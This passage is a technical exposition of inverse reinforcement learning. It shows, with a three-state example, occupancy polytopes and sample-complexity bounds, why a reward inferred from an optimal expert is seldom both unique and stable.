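The case t = 0 falls in Regime 2. The first two inequalities become R2 ≥ R1 and R1 ≥ R2, so states 1 and 2 must have equal rewards, and the third inequality requires these rewards to be nonnegative. Up to an additive constant, the only nonconstant rewards left are positive multiples of (1, 1, 0). Subtracting 1 from each entry gives (0, 0, −1), a penalty for being in state 3. In states 1 and 2 the expert gains nothing by playing a1, since either action leads to state 3 with probability 1/3, but in state 3 a1 is strictly better.

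At t = 0.01, the first two inequalities become R2 ≥ 0.97 R1 and R1 ≥ 0.97 R2. Neither reward can be negative, because if R1 were, the third inequality would make R2 positive and the second would then make R1 positive, a contradiction. The same argument applies to R2. If one reward is zero, so is the other, so both are positive in any non-constant solution, and R2/R1 can lie anywhere from 0.97 to 1/0.97 ≈ 1.031. The compatible rewards now form a wedge about 1.7 degrees wide around (1, 1, 0). In its interior, a1 is strictly better in every state, so the problem is in Regime 3.

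At t = −0.01, the inequalities are R2 ≥ 1.03 R1 and R1 ≥ 1.03 R2. Adding them gives R1 + R2 ≥ 1.03 (R1 + R2), so R1 + R2 ≤ 0. The third inequality implies R1 + R2 ≥ 0, so R2 = −R1. Substituting this into the first inequality gives R1 ≤ 0, and into the second, R1 ≥ 0. Both rewards are therefore zero, so only constants are compatible and the problem is in Regime 1.

The conflict arises because a2 is now slightly less likely than a1 to lead from states 1 and 2 to state 3. An expert that dislikes state 3 should play a2 in states 1 and 2, and one that likes state 3 should play a2 in state 3, where a2 has a 50% chance of staying.

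| t | Chance that a2 leads from state 1 or 2 to state 3 | Compatible values of R2/R1 when R3 = 0 | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 32.3% | none | 1 |
| 0 | 33.3% | exactly 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 34.3% | 0.97 to 1.031 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 43.3% | 0.7 to 1.429 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 66.7% | any, if neither reward is negative | 3 |

The convex hull gives the same answer. With the third entries dropped, F1 is (−1/3 + t, 1/3), F2 is (1/3, −1/3 + t) and F3 is (1/12, 1/12). The midpoint between F1 and F2 is (t/2, t/2). At t = 0 this midpoint is the origin, so the origin lies on an edge of the triangle. For small positive t the edge moves towards F3, leaving the origin outside. The midpoint is then the nearest point of the triangle to the origin, and as a reward it is a multiple of (1, 1, 0), the centre of the wedge. For small negative t the edge moves the other way and the origin is inside. At t = −0.01, weights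 of about 0.47 on F1, 0.47 on F2 and 0.06 on F3 average the three vectors to zero.

In larger problems an observer can find the regime with linear programs. The first fixes the last reward at 0, limits the others to between −1 and 1, and finds the largest s such that F(a, i) R ≥ s for every a and i. If s is positive, the problem is in Regime 3. Otherwise s is zero, because R = 0 always achieves that. To separate Regimes 1 and 2, the observer maximises and minimises each reward in turn, subject to F(a, i) R ≥ 0. If every answer is zero, only constant rewards are compatible. A grid of 256 states needs up to 510 of these further programs. Because computers round, they cannot reliably distinguish s = 0 from a very small positive s.

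### Which of Hadamard's criteria each regime meets

In Regime 1 only degenerate rewards are compatible, so the problem fails Hadamard's first requirement.

Problems in Regime 2 usually, but not always, have a non-degenerate solution. Suppose that t = 0 and that a2 in state 3 leads back to state 3 with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2, for instance with q3 = (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). Both actions now lead to state 3 with probability 1/3 from every state, so the agent cannot influence how often it visits state 3. The constraint vectors all lie on one line, with the origin between them, and both (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0) are compatible. Neither is constant, but every policy is optimal under either one, so removing the constants does not always remove all the degenerate state-only rewards.

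Where an informative reward exists, the observer's choice among compatible rewards matters. At t = 0 in the original example, the compatible rewards are the sums of a constant and a nonnegative multiple of (1, 1, 0). With any positive multiple, the expert is indifferent in states 1 and 2, which is unavoidable, and strictly prefers a1 in state 3. With a multiple of zero, the expert is also indifferent in state 3. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves more generally that a reward in the relative interior of the compatible set, away from its edges, makes optimal only the behaviour that every compatible reward makes optimal.

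Regime 2 is also the only regime in which a problem with three or more states can have a unique solution, up to scale and a constant. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) study a learner that shapes the environment in which a human acts, for example by unlocking doors in a maze, and tries to infer the human's reward from the response. They prove that such uniqueness is possible in general by constructing ideal learning environments, which leave only one reward direction plus constants. However, a unique solution requires constraint vectors perpendicular to the true reward, so a designer would have to know the reward to build the environment in one attempt.

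In Regime 3 a solution exists, but with three or more states it is never unique, because a full-dimensional cone in two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions. In the example, experts with true rewards (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0.98, 0) behave identically at t = 0.01.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Well posed problem* gives the usual definition of Hadamard's third requirement. For any tolerance ε in the solution, there must be a δ such that data less than δ apart lead to solutions less than ε apart. Regime 3 meets this requirement if the solution is the whole set of compatible rewards. For example, when t rises from 0.010 to 0.011, the range of R2/R1 widens only from 0.970–1.031 to 0.967–1.034. But a tiny change in the data may exclude an individual reward at the edge of the range, and if the expert's true reward lies there, the observer may wrongly exclude it.

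At t = 0 no δ works, since any negative t, however close to zero, leaves no solution at all.

| With three or more states | Regime 1 | Regime 2 | Regime 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible rewards besides constants | none | some, all with ties | a cone of full dimension |
| Existence | fails | usually holds | holds |
| Uniqueness up to scale and a constant | nothing to compare | possible | fails |
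| Effect of a small change in transition probabilities | still no solution | solutions may vanish or multiply | the cone moves slightly |

### Why only Regime 2 is fragile

The regime depends on the sign of the best score that any non-constant reward achieves. A reward's score is the smallest of its inner products with the constraint vectors, after its last entry is fixed at 0 and it is scaled to length 1. A reward with a negative score is incompatible. The best score is positive in Regime 3, zero in Regime 2 and negative in Regime 1. In the example, (1, 1, 0) has the best score at every t near zero. That score is t/√2, which is about 0.007 at t = 0.01 and −0.007 at t = −0.01.

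The constraint vectors change continuously with the transition probabilities because the matrix I − γP_a1 is invertible when γ is less than 1, so the best score changes continuously too. If the score is positive or negative, it keeps its sign under small enough changes, and the problem stays in its regime. If the score is zero, even a small change may make it positive or negative.

How large a change a problem can withstand depends on how far its score is from zero. For Regime 3, Komanduru and Honorio measure this distance with the margin β, the best score among rewards whose absolute values sum to 1. In the later *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021) admit only strictly optimal policies. They point out that every problem with a strict solution has some positive margin, so assuming a margin excludes no further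 problems, though the margin may be very small.

Linear programming has a general theory of this behaviour. In *Some preconditioners for systems of linear inequalities*, Peña, Roshchina and Soheili (2013) consider whether a list of vectors has a weighted sum of zero, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero, and whether some nonzero y has a nonnegative inner product with every vector. At least one of these is always possible. When the vectors are the constraint vectors in n − 1 dimensions, such weights place the origin in their convex hull, and y is a non-constant compatible reward. Only the weights exist in Regime 1, both exist in Regime 2, and only the reward exists in Regime 3.

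If the answer to either question is yes for every problem in a convergent sequence, it is also yes for the limit. So if the answer is no for one problem, it is also no for all sufficiently close problems, which is why Regimes 1 and 3 are stable. Peña and colleagues call a problem ill-posed when both answers are yes.

Bürgisser and colleagues add that if there are more vectors than dimensions, arbitrarily small changes can turn an ill-posed system into either of the other kinds. An inverse problem always meets that condition, since it has at least n constraint vectors in n − 1 dimensions. But their result assumes the vectors can change freely, whereas an observer's constraint vectors come from probabilities, which cannot fall below zero and, in a deterministic environment, are mostly zero already.

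A direct construction avoids the problem. It is easiest to follow in terms of the expert's value function V, since each state-only reward corresponds to exactly one V. We start with a compatible V that is not constant and change the transition probabilities. From every state, we give a1 a small extra chance ε of leading to a state with the highest value, and give every other action the same extra chance of leading to a state with the lowest value, scaling down the original probabilities to make room. Every other action is now strictly worse than a1 under the same V, so the problem is in Regime 3.

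If the solution was unique, reversing the construction leads to Regime 1. Now a1 has the extra chance of reaching the worst state, and the other actions have the extra chance of reaching the best. Any V that still ranks these two states in the original order must therefore satisfy all the old inequalities strictly. No such V exists, because only the original V and its multiples satisfied the old inequalities, and in Regime 2 they satisfied at least one with equality. A nonconstant V that ranks the two states equally or in the opposite order violated some old inequality by an amount that a small enough ε cannot make up for, so only constant V remain.

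Therefore, with three or more states and state-only rewards, no finite inverse problem meets all of Hadamard's requirements. Regime 1 has no solution, Regime 3 has more than one, and a unique solution in Regime 2 disappears under some arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities.

Randomly chosen transition probabilities almost never produce Regime 2, because it is only the boundary between the other two, but some ordinary behaviour does. Suppose a bakery and a café are equally far from the station, and also equally far from the park. A person who can walk to either one chooses the bakery when coming from the station and the café when coming from the park. The first choice requires the bakery to be worth at least as much as the café, and the second requires the reverse. The two constraint vectors are negatives of each other, so the origin is their midpoint. Any non-constant reward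 that explains this behaviour must make the two places equally valuable. Someone who is indifferent between them and chooses on a whim will often behave this way.

If the observer knows the transition probabilities exactly, as in a board game, the observer can correctly infer that the person is indifferent. If the observer has to estimate them, slight errors in the chances of arriving at either place can lead the observer to find a contradiction or a range of possible preferences instead. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that a problem in Regime 2 would take an infinite number of samples to solve, and restrict their algorithm to Regime 3.

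## Why one optimal policy seldom singles out one reward

With state-only rewards and three or more states, a finite inverse problem never has a solution that is both unique and stable. The same conflict arises with state-action rewards, and one geometric argument covers both cases:

1. An agent's expected reward is a linear function of its occupancy, the discounted number of times it visits each state or plays each action there. The achievable occupancies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, like a polygon or a cube.
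2. A reward is a direction in the same space. It is compatible if no point of the polytope lies further out in that direction than the expert's occupancy.
3. Only one direction qualifies if the expert's occupancy lies on a facet (a flat side of the highest dimension) and on no smaller edge or corner.
4. Apart from the smallest problems, an expert can be there only if it is exactly indifferent between some actions, and a tiny change in the data can destroy the indifference.

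The geometry is standard mathematics. What one can question is how often real experts are exactly indifferent.

### The polytope of occupancies

Let m(i, a) be the discounted number of times an agent plays action a in state i, if it starts in state j with probability ρ(j). Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard criterion for which numbers are possible. None may be negative, and for every state j

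Σ_a m(j, a) = ρ(j) + γ Σ_{i,a} m(i, a) P_a(i, j).

The left side counts the visits to j, and the right side adds the chance of starting there to the discounted arrivals. These are n equations in nk unknowns, so the polytope has n(k − 1) dimensions. The agent's expected total reward is the sum of r(i, a) m(i, a), which is linear in m.

Dividing m(i, a) by the total visits to i recovers the policy, except in states the agent never visits. The occupancy contains no information about what the agent would do in those states, and *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that several deterministic policies can then share one occupancy. We therefore assume that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

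For the two rooms with γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either, the polytope has two dimensions and we can draw it. Let x be the discounted number of moves from the left room to the right, and y the number of moves back. The equations give 5 − 9x + 9y visits to the left room and 5 + 9x − 9y to the right. Since the agent cannot leave a room more often than it is there, the possible pairs (x, y) fill a long, thin quadrilateral with four corners:

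- (0, 0), staying put in both rooms;
- (0.5, 0), always going right;
- (0, 0.5), always going left;
- (5, 5), changing rooms at every step.

Randomised policies give the remaining points. An agent that tosses a coin in the left room to decide whether to stay or go right, and always stays in the right room, has x ≈ 0.45 and y = 0. This point is on the edge between the points for staying put and always going right. It is close to the latter because the agent soon ends up in the right room.

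### Normal cones

The normal cone at a point of a polytope is the set of directions in which no other point of the polytope is further along. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes the feasible reward set, the set of rewards r compatible with an expert whose occupancy is m, as the normal cone at m.

Adding a degenerate reward changes every occupancy's total by the same amount, so we can ignore the degenerate part of a reward. In the two rooms, that reduces a state-action reward from four numbers to two, the gains from one more move right and from one more move left. The true reward, which pays 1 per step in the right room, gives a total of 5 + 9x − 9y, so its direction is (9, −9). The copying reward gives 5 + 10x − 10y. Its two numbers, (10, −10), are a positive multiple of (9, −9), so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

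At the corner for always going right, the normal cone is a wedge of infinitely many directions (g, h), those with g ≥ 0 and h ≤ −0.9g. The cones at the four corners together cover all directions, so every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, traces the study of such regions to a 1966 paper by R. D. Smallwood.

The cones also explain why the inverse problem is so underdetermined. There are infinitely many reward directions but only kⁿ deterministic policies. As the reward changes gradually, the optimal policy stays the same until the reward crosses into another cone, and then it jumps. Wu and colleagues encounter these jumps in a study of a defender who places decoys in a computer network to steer an attacker. A small error about what the attacker wants can sharply reduce the defender's payoff.

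The cone's dimension depends on where the occupancy lies in the polytope. At a vertex, the cone has the same dimension as the polytope. Its dimension is one lower on an edge, two lower on a two-dimensional face, and so on. On a facet, the cone is a single ray perpendicular to the facet. Inside the polytope, no direction remains, so only degenerate rewards are compatible.

### Rewards that depend on the action

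With state-action rewards, the occupancy of a deterministic policy is always a vertex of the set of possible occupancies. It is zero for every action the policy does not play. If it were an average of two other occupancies, both would be zero for those actions too, because no entry can be negative. Both would then belong to the same policy and be identical. Conversely, the occupancy of a policy that randomises is never a vertex. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves both directions for long-run average objectives.

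The explicit formula for the feasible reward set allows a free penalty A(i, a) for each action a that the expert does not play in state i. If the expert plays p of the nk state-action pairs, the cone therefore has dimension nk − p, ignoring shaping. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) derive the same structure for tasks of fixed length, with separate penalties for each time step.

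In an MDP with n states and k actions, a deterministic expert plays n state-action pairs, which leaves the penalties on the other n(k − 1) pairs free. The reward is unique up to scale and shaping only if n(k − 1) = 1, which requires one state and two actions. For example, someone who drinks tea every day when coffee is also available prefers tea, and only the unit of that preference is left to find out. Skalse and Abate's exception for the ranking of policies is also the case of one state and two actions.

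The copying reward is a strict solution for any deterministic expert, so with state-action rewards, Regimes 1 and 2 never arise for such an expert. Batra adds that strict solutions lie arbitrarily close to every compatible reward, because a small bonus for each of the expert's actions breaks all ties in their favour.

An expert that plays every state-action pair but one leaves only one penalty free, so its reward is identified up to scale and shaping. In the two rooms, for example, an agent that tosses a coin in the left room and always stays in the right one has a reward equivalent to a penalty for leaving the right room. The polytope has one facet for each state-action pair, so exactly optimal experts can identify at most nk different rewards, each equivalent to a penalty for one action in one state. In the 16-by-16 grid with five actions, that is at most 1,280 rewards out of a 1,024-dimensional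 continuum.

Such an identification fails under small changes in the policy. If the agent in the two rooms leaves the right room once in a million visits, its occupancy moves from the edge into the interior, and the fine is no longer compatible with its policy. A single mistaken action can have this effect. Errors in the transition probabilities matter less here, because the fine remains the only candidate and the shaping terms change only slightly.

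### Rewards that depend only on the state

When rewards depend only on the state, only the total number of visits to each state matters. Summing the occupancies over actions gives these totals and projects the polytope onto a smaller one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that the projection is a polytope for long-run state frequencies, and the same argument works for discounted visits. The projected polytope has at most n − 1 dimensions because the visits to all states add up to a fixed number.

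A deterministic policy need not be at a vertex after the projection. In the two rooms, the projected polytope is a line segment on which the number of visits to the right room runs from 0.5 to 9.5. Always going left gives the lower end, and always going right gives the upper end. Staying put and changing rooms at every step are different corners of the quadrilateral, but both project to the midpoint, with 5 visits to each room.

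| Behaviour in the two rooms | Compatible state-action rewards | Compatible state-only rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | infinitely many | one |
| Changes rooms at every step | infinitely many | none |
| Tosses a coin in the left room, stays in the right | one | none |
| Tosses a coin in both rooms | none | none |

The table leaves out degenerate rewards and counts rewards as one if they differ only by a positive factor and a degenerate reward.

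Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a similar example of an agent that alternates between two states although it could remain in either. No state-only reward makes that behaviour uniquely optimal. The same limit applies to Wu and colleagues' defender, who can add rewards only to states. In some ordinary networks, no placement of decoys gives the attacker a single best response.

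If this projected polytope has its full n − 1 dimensions and the observer lists no action twice, the position of a deterministic expert's problem in the polytope determines its regime. The problem is in Regime 1 inside the polytope, in Regime 3 at a vertex, and in Regime 2 elsewhere on the boundary. With three or more states, the reward is unique exactly when the problem lies in the interior of a facet, which is part of Regime 2. With exactly three states, the polytope is a polygon and every boundary point except a vertex lies in the interior of a facet, so Regime 2 always gives a unique reward, as in the three-state example at t = 0.

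With two states, the polytope is a segment and each endpoint is both a vertex and a facet, so uniqueness and strict optimality are compatible. The tea drinker example is also an exception because its polytope is a segment.

An example of Batra's shows how robust the two-state case is to wrong transition probabilities. From state 0, action b leads to state 1 with probability 0.6 and action a with probability 0.2. From state 1, b stays there with probability 0.5 and a with probability 0.3. In a second environment, the probabilities for b and a are 0.5 and 0.4 from state 0, and 0.5 and 0.2 from state 1. In both environments, always playing b is optimal exactly when state 1 has at least as high a reward as state 0. An observer who confused the two environments would still draw the same conclusion about the rewards, since it is enough to know which action is more likely to lead to state 1. But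 if the expert occasionally plays a and the observer assumes exact optimality, only equal rewards remain possible.

Something similar to the exception can happen in worlds with more states if the agent has very little influence. Suppose there are three states, and in each of them a1 leads to a uniformly random state, while a2 leads to a state drawn from another distribution q that is the same for all three. The agent can then shift visits only along one line, so the polytope is again a segment. Always playing a1 is in Regime 3, yet the reward is unique up to scale and the addition of any degenerate reward, not just constants. This uniqueness is also fragile, because if the effects of a2 differ even slightly between states, the segment generally widens into a polygon and the single ray of rewards into a wedge.

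### How often experts show ties

A typical reward produces no ties between actions with different effects. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that a state-only reward drawn at random from any continuous distribution has a unique optimal state occupancy with probability 1. A tie requires two actions with different effects to have exactly equal expected future values, which almost never happens with a randomly drawn reward. A similar result holds when the environment varies instead of the reward. For tasks of fixed length, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the optimal policy is unique in all environments outside a set of volume zero.

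One tie is also not enough. For a deterministic expert to identify a state-only reward among n ≥ 3 states, the tied constraint vectors must bound the reward from every side, which takes at least n − 1 of them, or 255 exact ties in the 256-state grid. With state-action rewards, the expert must also randomise between tied actions, because an expert that is indifferent between two actions but always takes the same one behaves just like an expert that prefers it.

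However, people do not draw rewards from continuous distributions. Many goals are simple, such as reaching a particular place, and simple goals in regular environments produce many ties between actions. Suppose a robot on the 16-by-16 grid receives 1 per step in one corner and 0 everywhere else. In the 225 cells outside that corner's row and column, two moves bring the robot one step closer, and both are optimal. There are about 155 million shortest routes from the opposite corner. A result about almost all rewards does not apply to this reward, although the problem is a standard test.

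Even if the robot shows all the tied optimal actions, they do not single out the reward. An observer who admits only state-only rewards can conclude that the value of a cell depends only on its distance from the corner and does not increase with distance. There are 31 possible distances, from 0 to 30 steps, so after removing a constant the compatible rewards form a cone with 30 dimensions. This is far fewer than the 255 dimensions for a typical strictly optimal policy, but still many more than one. The robot plays 483 of the 1,280 state-action pairs, so with state-action rewards the penalties for the other 797 remain free.

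Symmetry in the environment produces a tie only if the reward is symmetric as well. Turner and colleagues find symmetries in many environments, but swapping two symmetric parts generally turns a reward that favours one part into a different reward that favours the other.

Turner's thesis has to exclude duplicate actions from its proof because they tie under every state-only reward, which also means their ties give no information about the reward. So the objection is right that exact ties are common in practice, especially in designed environments. But ties that identify the reward need not be common, because they must be numerous, informative and visible in the expert's behaviour.

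### Inverse linear programming

Operations researchers have studied the same geometry without Markov decision processes. A linear program minimises a linear cost, or maximises a linear payoff, over a polytope. In *Inverse Optimization*, Ahuja and Orlin (2001) start from an observed solution and look for costs that would make it optimal. In one of their applications, from seismology, earthquake waves are assumed to take the fastest path through the ground, so their arrival times at observation stations contain information about how quickly they cross each block of rock.

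Finding an optimal policy is itself a linear program, which maximises the sum of r(i, a) m(i, a) over the polytope of occupancies. Ahuja and Orlin's test for compatible costs uses complementary slackness, a standard optimality condition that pairs each constraint with a price. Here the price for state i is its value V(i), and the condition is

V(i) ≥ r(i, a) + γ P_a(i) V, with equality wherever m(i, a) > 0.

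The difference between the two sides is the penalty A(i, a), so the condition restates the explicit formula for the feasible reward set. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) use the same condition for continuous states and actions, and note that it reduces to the known feasible set in the finite case.

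Ahuja and Orlin avoid the lack of uniqueness by assuming that the observer already has an estimate of the costs and wants the compatible costs closest to it. Whether this is satisfactory depends on the purpose. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu's review *Inverse Optimization* (2021) distinguishes between design and estimation. A transport planner who sets tolls to spread drivers out efficiently can use any tolls that work, so a large set of solutions only gives the planner more choice. But a researcher who wants to know what drivers value can't choose freely among the compatible costs.

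Later work found that choosing a single answer from noisy data makes that answer unstable. *Quantile Inverse Optimization* (Shahmoradi and Lee, 2019) gives an example in which a decision maker chooses two quantities between 0 and 2.5, and an observer has four imprecise records of the choice. The usual method finds the objective that requires the smallest total correction to the records. At first it infers that the decision maker cares only about the second quantity, because that objective requires a total correction of 1.4, against 1.6 for the alternative. After two of the records shift by 0.1 in each coordinate, the two totals swap, and the method infers that only the first quantity matters.

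The jump occurs because the usual method always returns a direction perpendicular to a facet. Only these directions can be identified uniquely from the choices of an exactly optimal decision maker, and there are finitely many of them, so the answer cannot change gradually. Applied to occupancies, the method would return a penalty for one action in one state, whatever the expert's real reward was.

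Shahmoradi and Lee propose two measures of stability. Inverse stability is the smallest shift in the data that rules out every objective the method originally found. Forward stability concerns how far the decisions that are optimal under the inferred objective can lie from the observed ones. They note that the two often conflict. A constant reward has perfect inverse stability because no data rule it out, but it has the worst possible forward stability because it makes every policy optimal.

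## Errors in the estimated transition probabilities

In Regime 3, infinitely many rewards are compatible and the observer needs only one. Finding one is easy with exact transition probabilities. With estimated probabilities, the observer solves the inequalities for the estimated vectors F̂, and the solution may violate the true inequalities. Whether it does depends on how large the errors are compared with the problem's distance from Regime 2, which Komanduru and Honorio measure with their margin β.

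### The margin as a distance

An inverse problem is β-strictly separable if some reward R* satisfies

|R*(1)| + … + |R*(n)| = 1 and F(a, i) R* ≥ β > 0 for every state i and every action a other than a1.

The L1 norm ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of R's entries. It must be fixed because doubling a reward doubles all its gaps, the products F(a, i) R. From here on, β is the largest number for which such a reward exists.

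Adding a constant to a reward does not change its gaps but can change its norm. In the three-state example, (1, 1, 0) has gaps of t, t and 1/6 and a norm of 2. Subtracting 1 from every entry gives (0, 0, −1), which has the same gaps and a norm of 1. So β is at least t when t is between 0 and 1/6.

To show that β is no larger, we can use a game in which the observer picks a reward with an L1 norm of at most 1, and an opponent picks nonnegative weights on the constraint vectors that sum to 1. The observer wins the weighted average of the gaps. If the opponent moves second, it puts all the weight on the smallest gap, so the observer's best result is β. If the observer moves second, the opponent's weights have already fixed a point in the convex hull of the constraint vectors. The observer then does best by putting the whole reward on the point's largest coordinate in absolute value, with the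 matching sign, and wins that absolute value.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the order of moves makes no difference in such a game. Therefore

β = the smallest value, over all points of the convex hull, of the point's largest absolute coordinate.

In other words, β is the distance from the origin to the hull, where the length of a vector is its largest absolute coordinate. The identity is well known in the theory of boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer (2010), in *On the equivalence of weak learnability and linear separability*, derive it from a more general duality theorem, and Kakade, in *Boosting*, proves it from the minimax theorem in three lines.

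In the example, the point halfway between F1 and F2 is (t/2, t/2, −t). Its largest absolute coordinate is t, so β cannot exceed t, and the two bounds together give β = t.

The distance β from the origin to the hull is also the distance to the edge of Regime 3. If every entry of every constraint vector changes by less than β, every point of the hull moves by less than β in each coordinate, so none can reach the origin. A change of exactly β can be enough. Subtracting the hull's nearest point from every constraint vector puts the origin in the hull, and R* still satisfies every inequality, so the problem is now in Regime 2. In the example, this means lowering the probability that a2 leads to state 3 by t in all three states, which makes F1 and F2 point in opposite directions.

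In the 1990s, James Renegar defined such a measure for linear programming, the distance to ill-posedness. It is the size of the smallest change to a system's data after which arbitrarily small further changes can make the system either solvable or unsolvable. This size depends on the norm, and *A data-independent distance to infeasibility for linear conic systems* (Peña and Roshchina, 2018) allows arbitrary norms. With the L1 norm for rewards and the largest-coordinate norm for gaps, the size of a change is its largest entry, and Renegar's distance for the Ng–Russell inequalities is β. Peña and Roshchina's proof then uses the same construction as above, because the smallest change that makes the system ill-posed subtracts the same vector from every row.

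Renegar's condition number is the size of the data divided by this distance. In the example at t = 0.01, the largest entry of any constraint vector is 1/3, so the condition number is about 33. Poor conditioning adds only modestly to the computation. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Interior-Point Algorithms*, Renegar proved that the work needed to solve a linear program grows only with the logarithm of its condition number. Poor conditioning matters far more to an observer who has to estimate the data, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. If β is ten times smaller, the observer needs a hundred times as many samples.

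### A method and its guarantee

Komanduru and Honorio propose choosing the reward R̂ that solves

minimise ‖R‖₁ subject to F̂(a, i) R ≥ 1 for every state i and every action a other than a1.

This is a form of support vector machine, a method that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group is the estimated constraint vectors and the other is the origin. The 1 on the right-hand side excludes constant rewards, whose gaps are all zero. Any strict solution can be scaled to meet the constraint, so any other positive number would work too.

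Minimizing the norm with all gaps at least 1 is equivalent, up to scaling, to maximizing the smallest gap with a norm of 1. The norm of the solution is therefore 1/β̂, where β̂ is the margin of the estimated problem. Dexter and colleagues measure margins this way in their work on continuous states, running their own version of the method on exact data and taking the reciprocal of the solution's norm.

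Suppose that every entry of every F̂ is within ε of its true value. Komanduru and Honorio prove that R̂ is truly compatible if ε ≤ β/2. Their proof twice uses the fact that an error vector with entries of at most ε in absolute value changes the gap of a reward R by at most ε‖R‖₁.

R* has norm 1 and true gaps of at least β, so its estimated gaps are at least β − ε. If ε is less than β, the estimated problem therefore has a solution, and its margin β̂ is at least β − ε. The norm of R̂ is then at most 1/(β − ε).

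Second, R̂ has estimated gaps of at least 1, so its true gaps satisfy

F(a, i) R̂ ≥ 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁ ≥ 1 − ε/(β − ε).

The right-hand side is nonnegative exactly when ε ≤ β/2, and a smaller error gives a larger lower bound on the true gaps. If ε ≤ β/3, for example, every true gap is at least 1/2, so the expert's policy is the only optimal one under R̂.

If ε lies between β/2 and β, the program still has a solution, but the solution may be wrong. Whether it is depends on the shape of the problem. Take the three-state example with F3 as before and

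F1 = (−0.3, 0.31, −0.01), F2 = (0.03, −0.02, −0.01).

The margin is again 0.01, which the reward (0, 0, −1) attains. Now suppose that estimation errors of 0.006 turn these vectors into

F̂1 = (−0.3, 0.316, −0.016), F̂2 = (0.03, −0.026, −0.004).

The method returns a multiple of (0.036, 0, −1). Under the true F1, the gap of this reward has the same sign as −0.3 × 0.036 + 0.01 = −0.0008, so it is negative. An observer who trusted the reward would conclude that the expert should play a2 in state 1. In the original example, F1 and F2 are nearly mirror images, so their errors largely balance and the method tolerates errors of almost β.

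Once ε reaches β, the errors can carry the estimated problem out of Regime 3, and the program may have no solution at all.

### The number of samples

The guarantee concerns errors in F, but the observer controls only the number of observed transitions. Komanduru and Honorio connect the two with this bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned reward is truly compatible if the number m of samples satisfies

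m ≥ (64 / (αβ²)) × [((d − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²]² × log(4nk/δ).

Here n is the number of states, k the number of actions and γ the discount factor. Each row of a transition matrix has at most d nonzero entries, and every state is reachable from the starting state in one step with probability at least α. The logarithm is natural. An earlier version of the theorem has n in place of d, so the published version is better for environments such as grids, where each action leads to only a few cells.

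The constants come from three steps:

1. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound on the error of observed frequencies, m ≥ (4/(αη²)) log(4nk/δ) samples estimate every transition probability to within η, with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. An error of η in the transition probabilities causes an error of at most 2η((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)² in F. The power (1 − γ)² arises because P_a1 enters F through the whole series I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, and the possible error in each power of P_a1 grows with the exponent.
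3. The error in F must not exceed β/2. Solving for η and substituting it into the first step gives the bound.

The second step requires much more precise estimates of the transition probabilities when the discount factor γ is high. For β = 0.01 and three states, the observer has to know each probability to within about 0.0017 at γ = 0.1, and to within about 0.000009 at γ = 0.9.

As β approaches 0, the bound grows to infinity. Komanduru and Honorio treat Regime 2 as this limiting case, so they conclude that such a problem would take infinitely many samples.

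A practical difficulty is that the observer does not know β, which depends on the true transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio therefore add a check that the observer can make after solving the program. The first two steps give an error level for F from the number of samples alone:

ε = 2 √((4/(αm)) log(4nk/δ)) × ((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)².

The true gaps of R̂ are at least 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁, so the reward is compatible if ‖R̂‖₁ < 1/ε. (Komanduru and Honorio ask for a norm much smaller than 1/ε, but by their inequality any norm below 1/ε is enough.) Because ‖R̂‖₁ = 1/β̂, this condition holds when the estimated margin β̂ exceeds the possible error ε. An observer who accepts a reward only when the condition holds will accept an incompatible one with probability at most δ in any regime.

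In the modified example above, the norm of the faulty reward is about 204. With ε = 0.006 the limit is 167, so the check rejects the reward. A large norm is a warning because, by a general theorem in Renegar's *Some perturbation theory for linear programming* (1994), a linear program has a large optimal solution only if a small change in its data would make it or its dual infeasible.

### Testing the bound on the three-state example

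In the three-state example, a1 leads to a uniformly random state, and a2 leads from states 1 and 2 to state 3 with probability 1/3 + t. Suppose first that the observer knows the transition probabilities of a1 exactly and tries a2 N times in each state. Then, for any discount factor, F̂ is the uniform distribution minus the observed frequencies.

Let t₁ and t₂ be the observer's estimates of t from states 1 and 2, that is, the shares of trials that led to state 3, minus 1/3. If N is large, the third inequality still forces the rewards of states 1 and 2 to be positive when R3 = 0, and the first two become

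R2 ≥ (1 − 3t₁) R1 and R1 ≥ (1 − 3t₂) R2.

Both inequalities can hold strictly only if (1 − 3t₁)(1 − 3t₂) < 1. For small estimates, this is almost equivalent to t₁ + t₂ > 0. So the method finds a reward if a2 led to state 3 in more than a third of the 2N trials from states 1 and 2.

At t = 0 the expected share is exactly a third, so even as N grows, about half of all datasets yield no solution. The other half yield a reward, but rarely a truly compatible one, because the truly compatible rewards give states 1 and 2 equal values. The estimated reward does so only if the two counts are equal.

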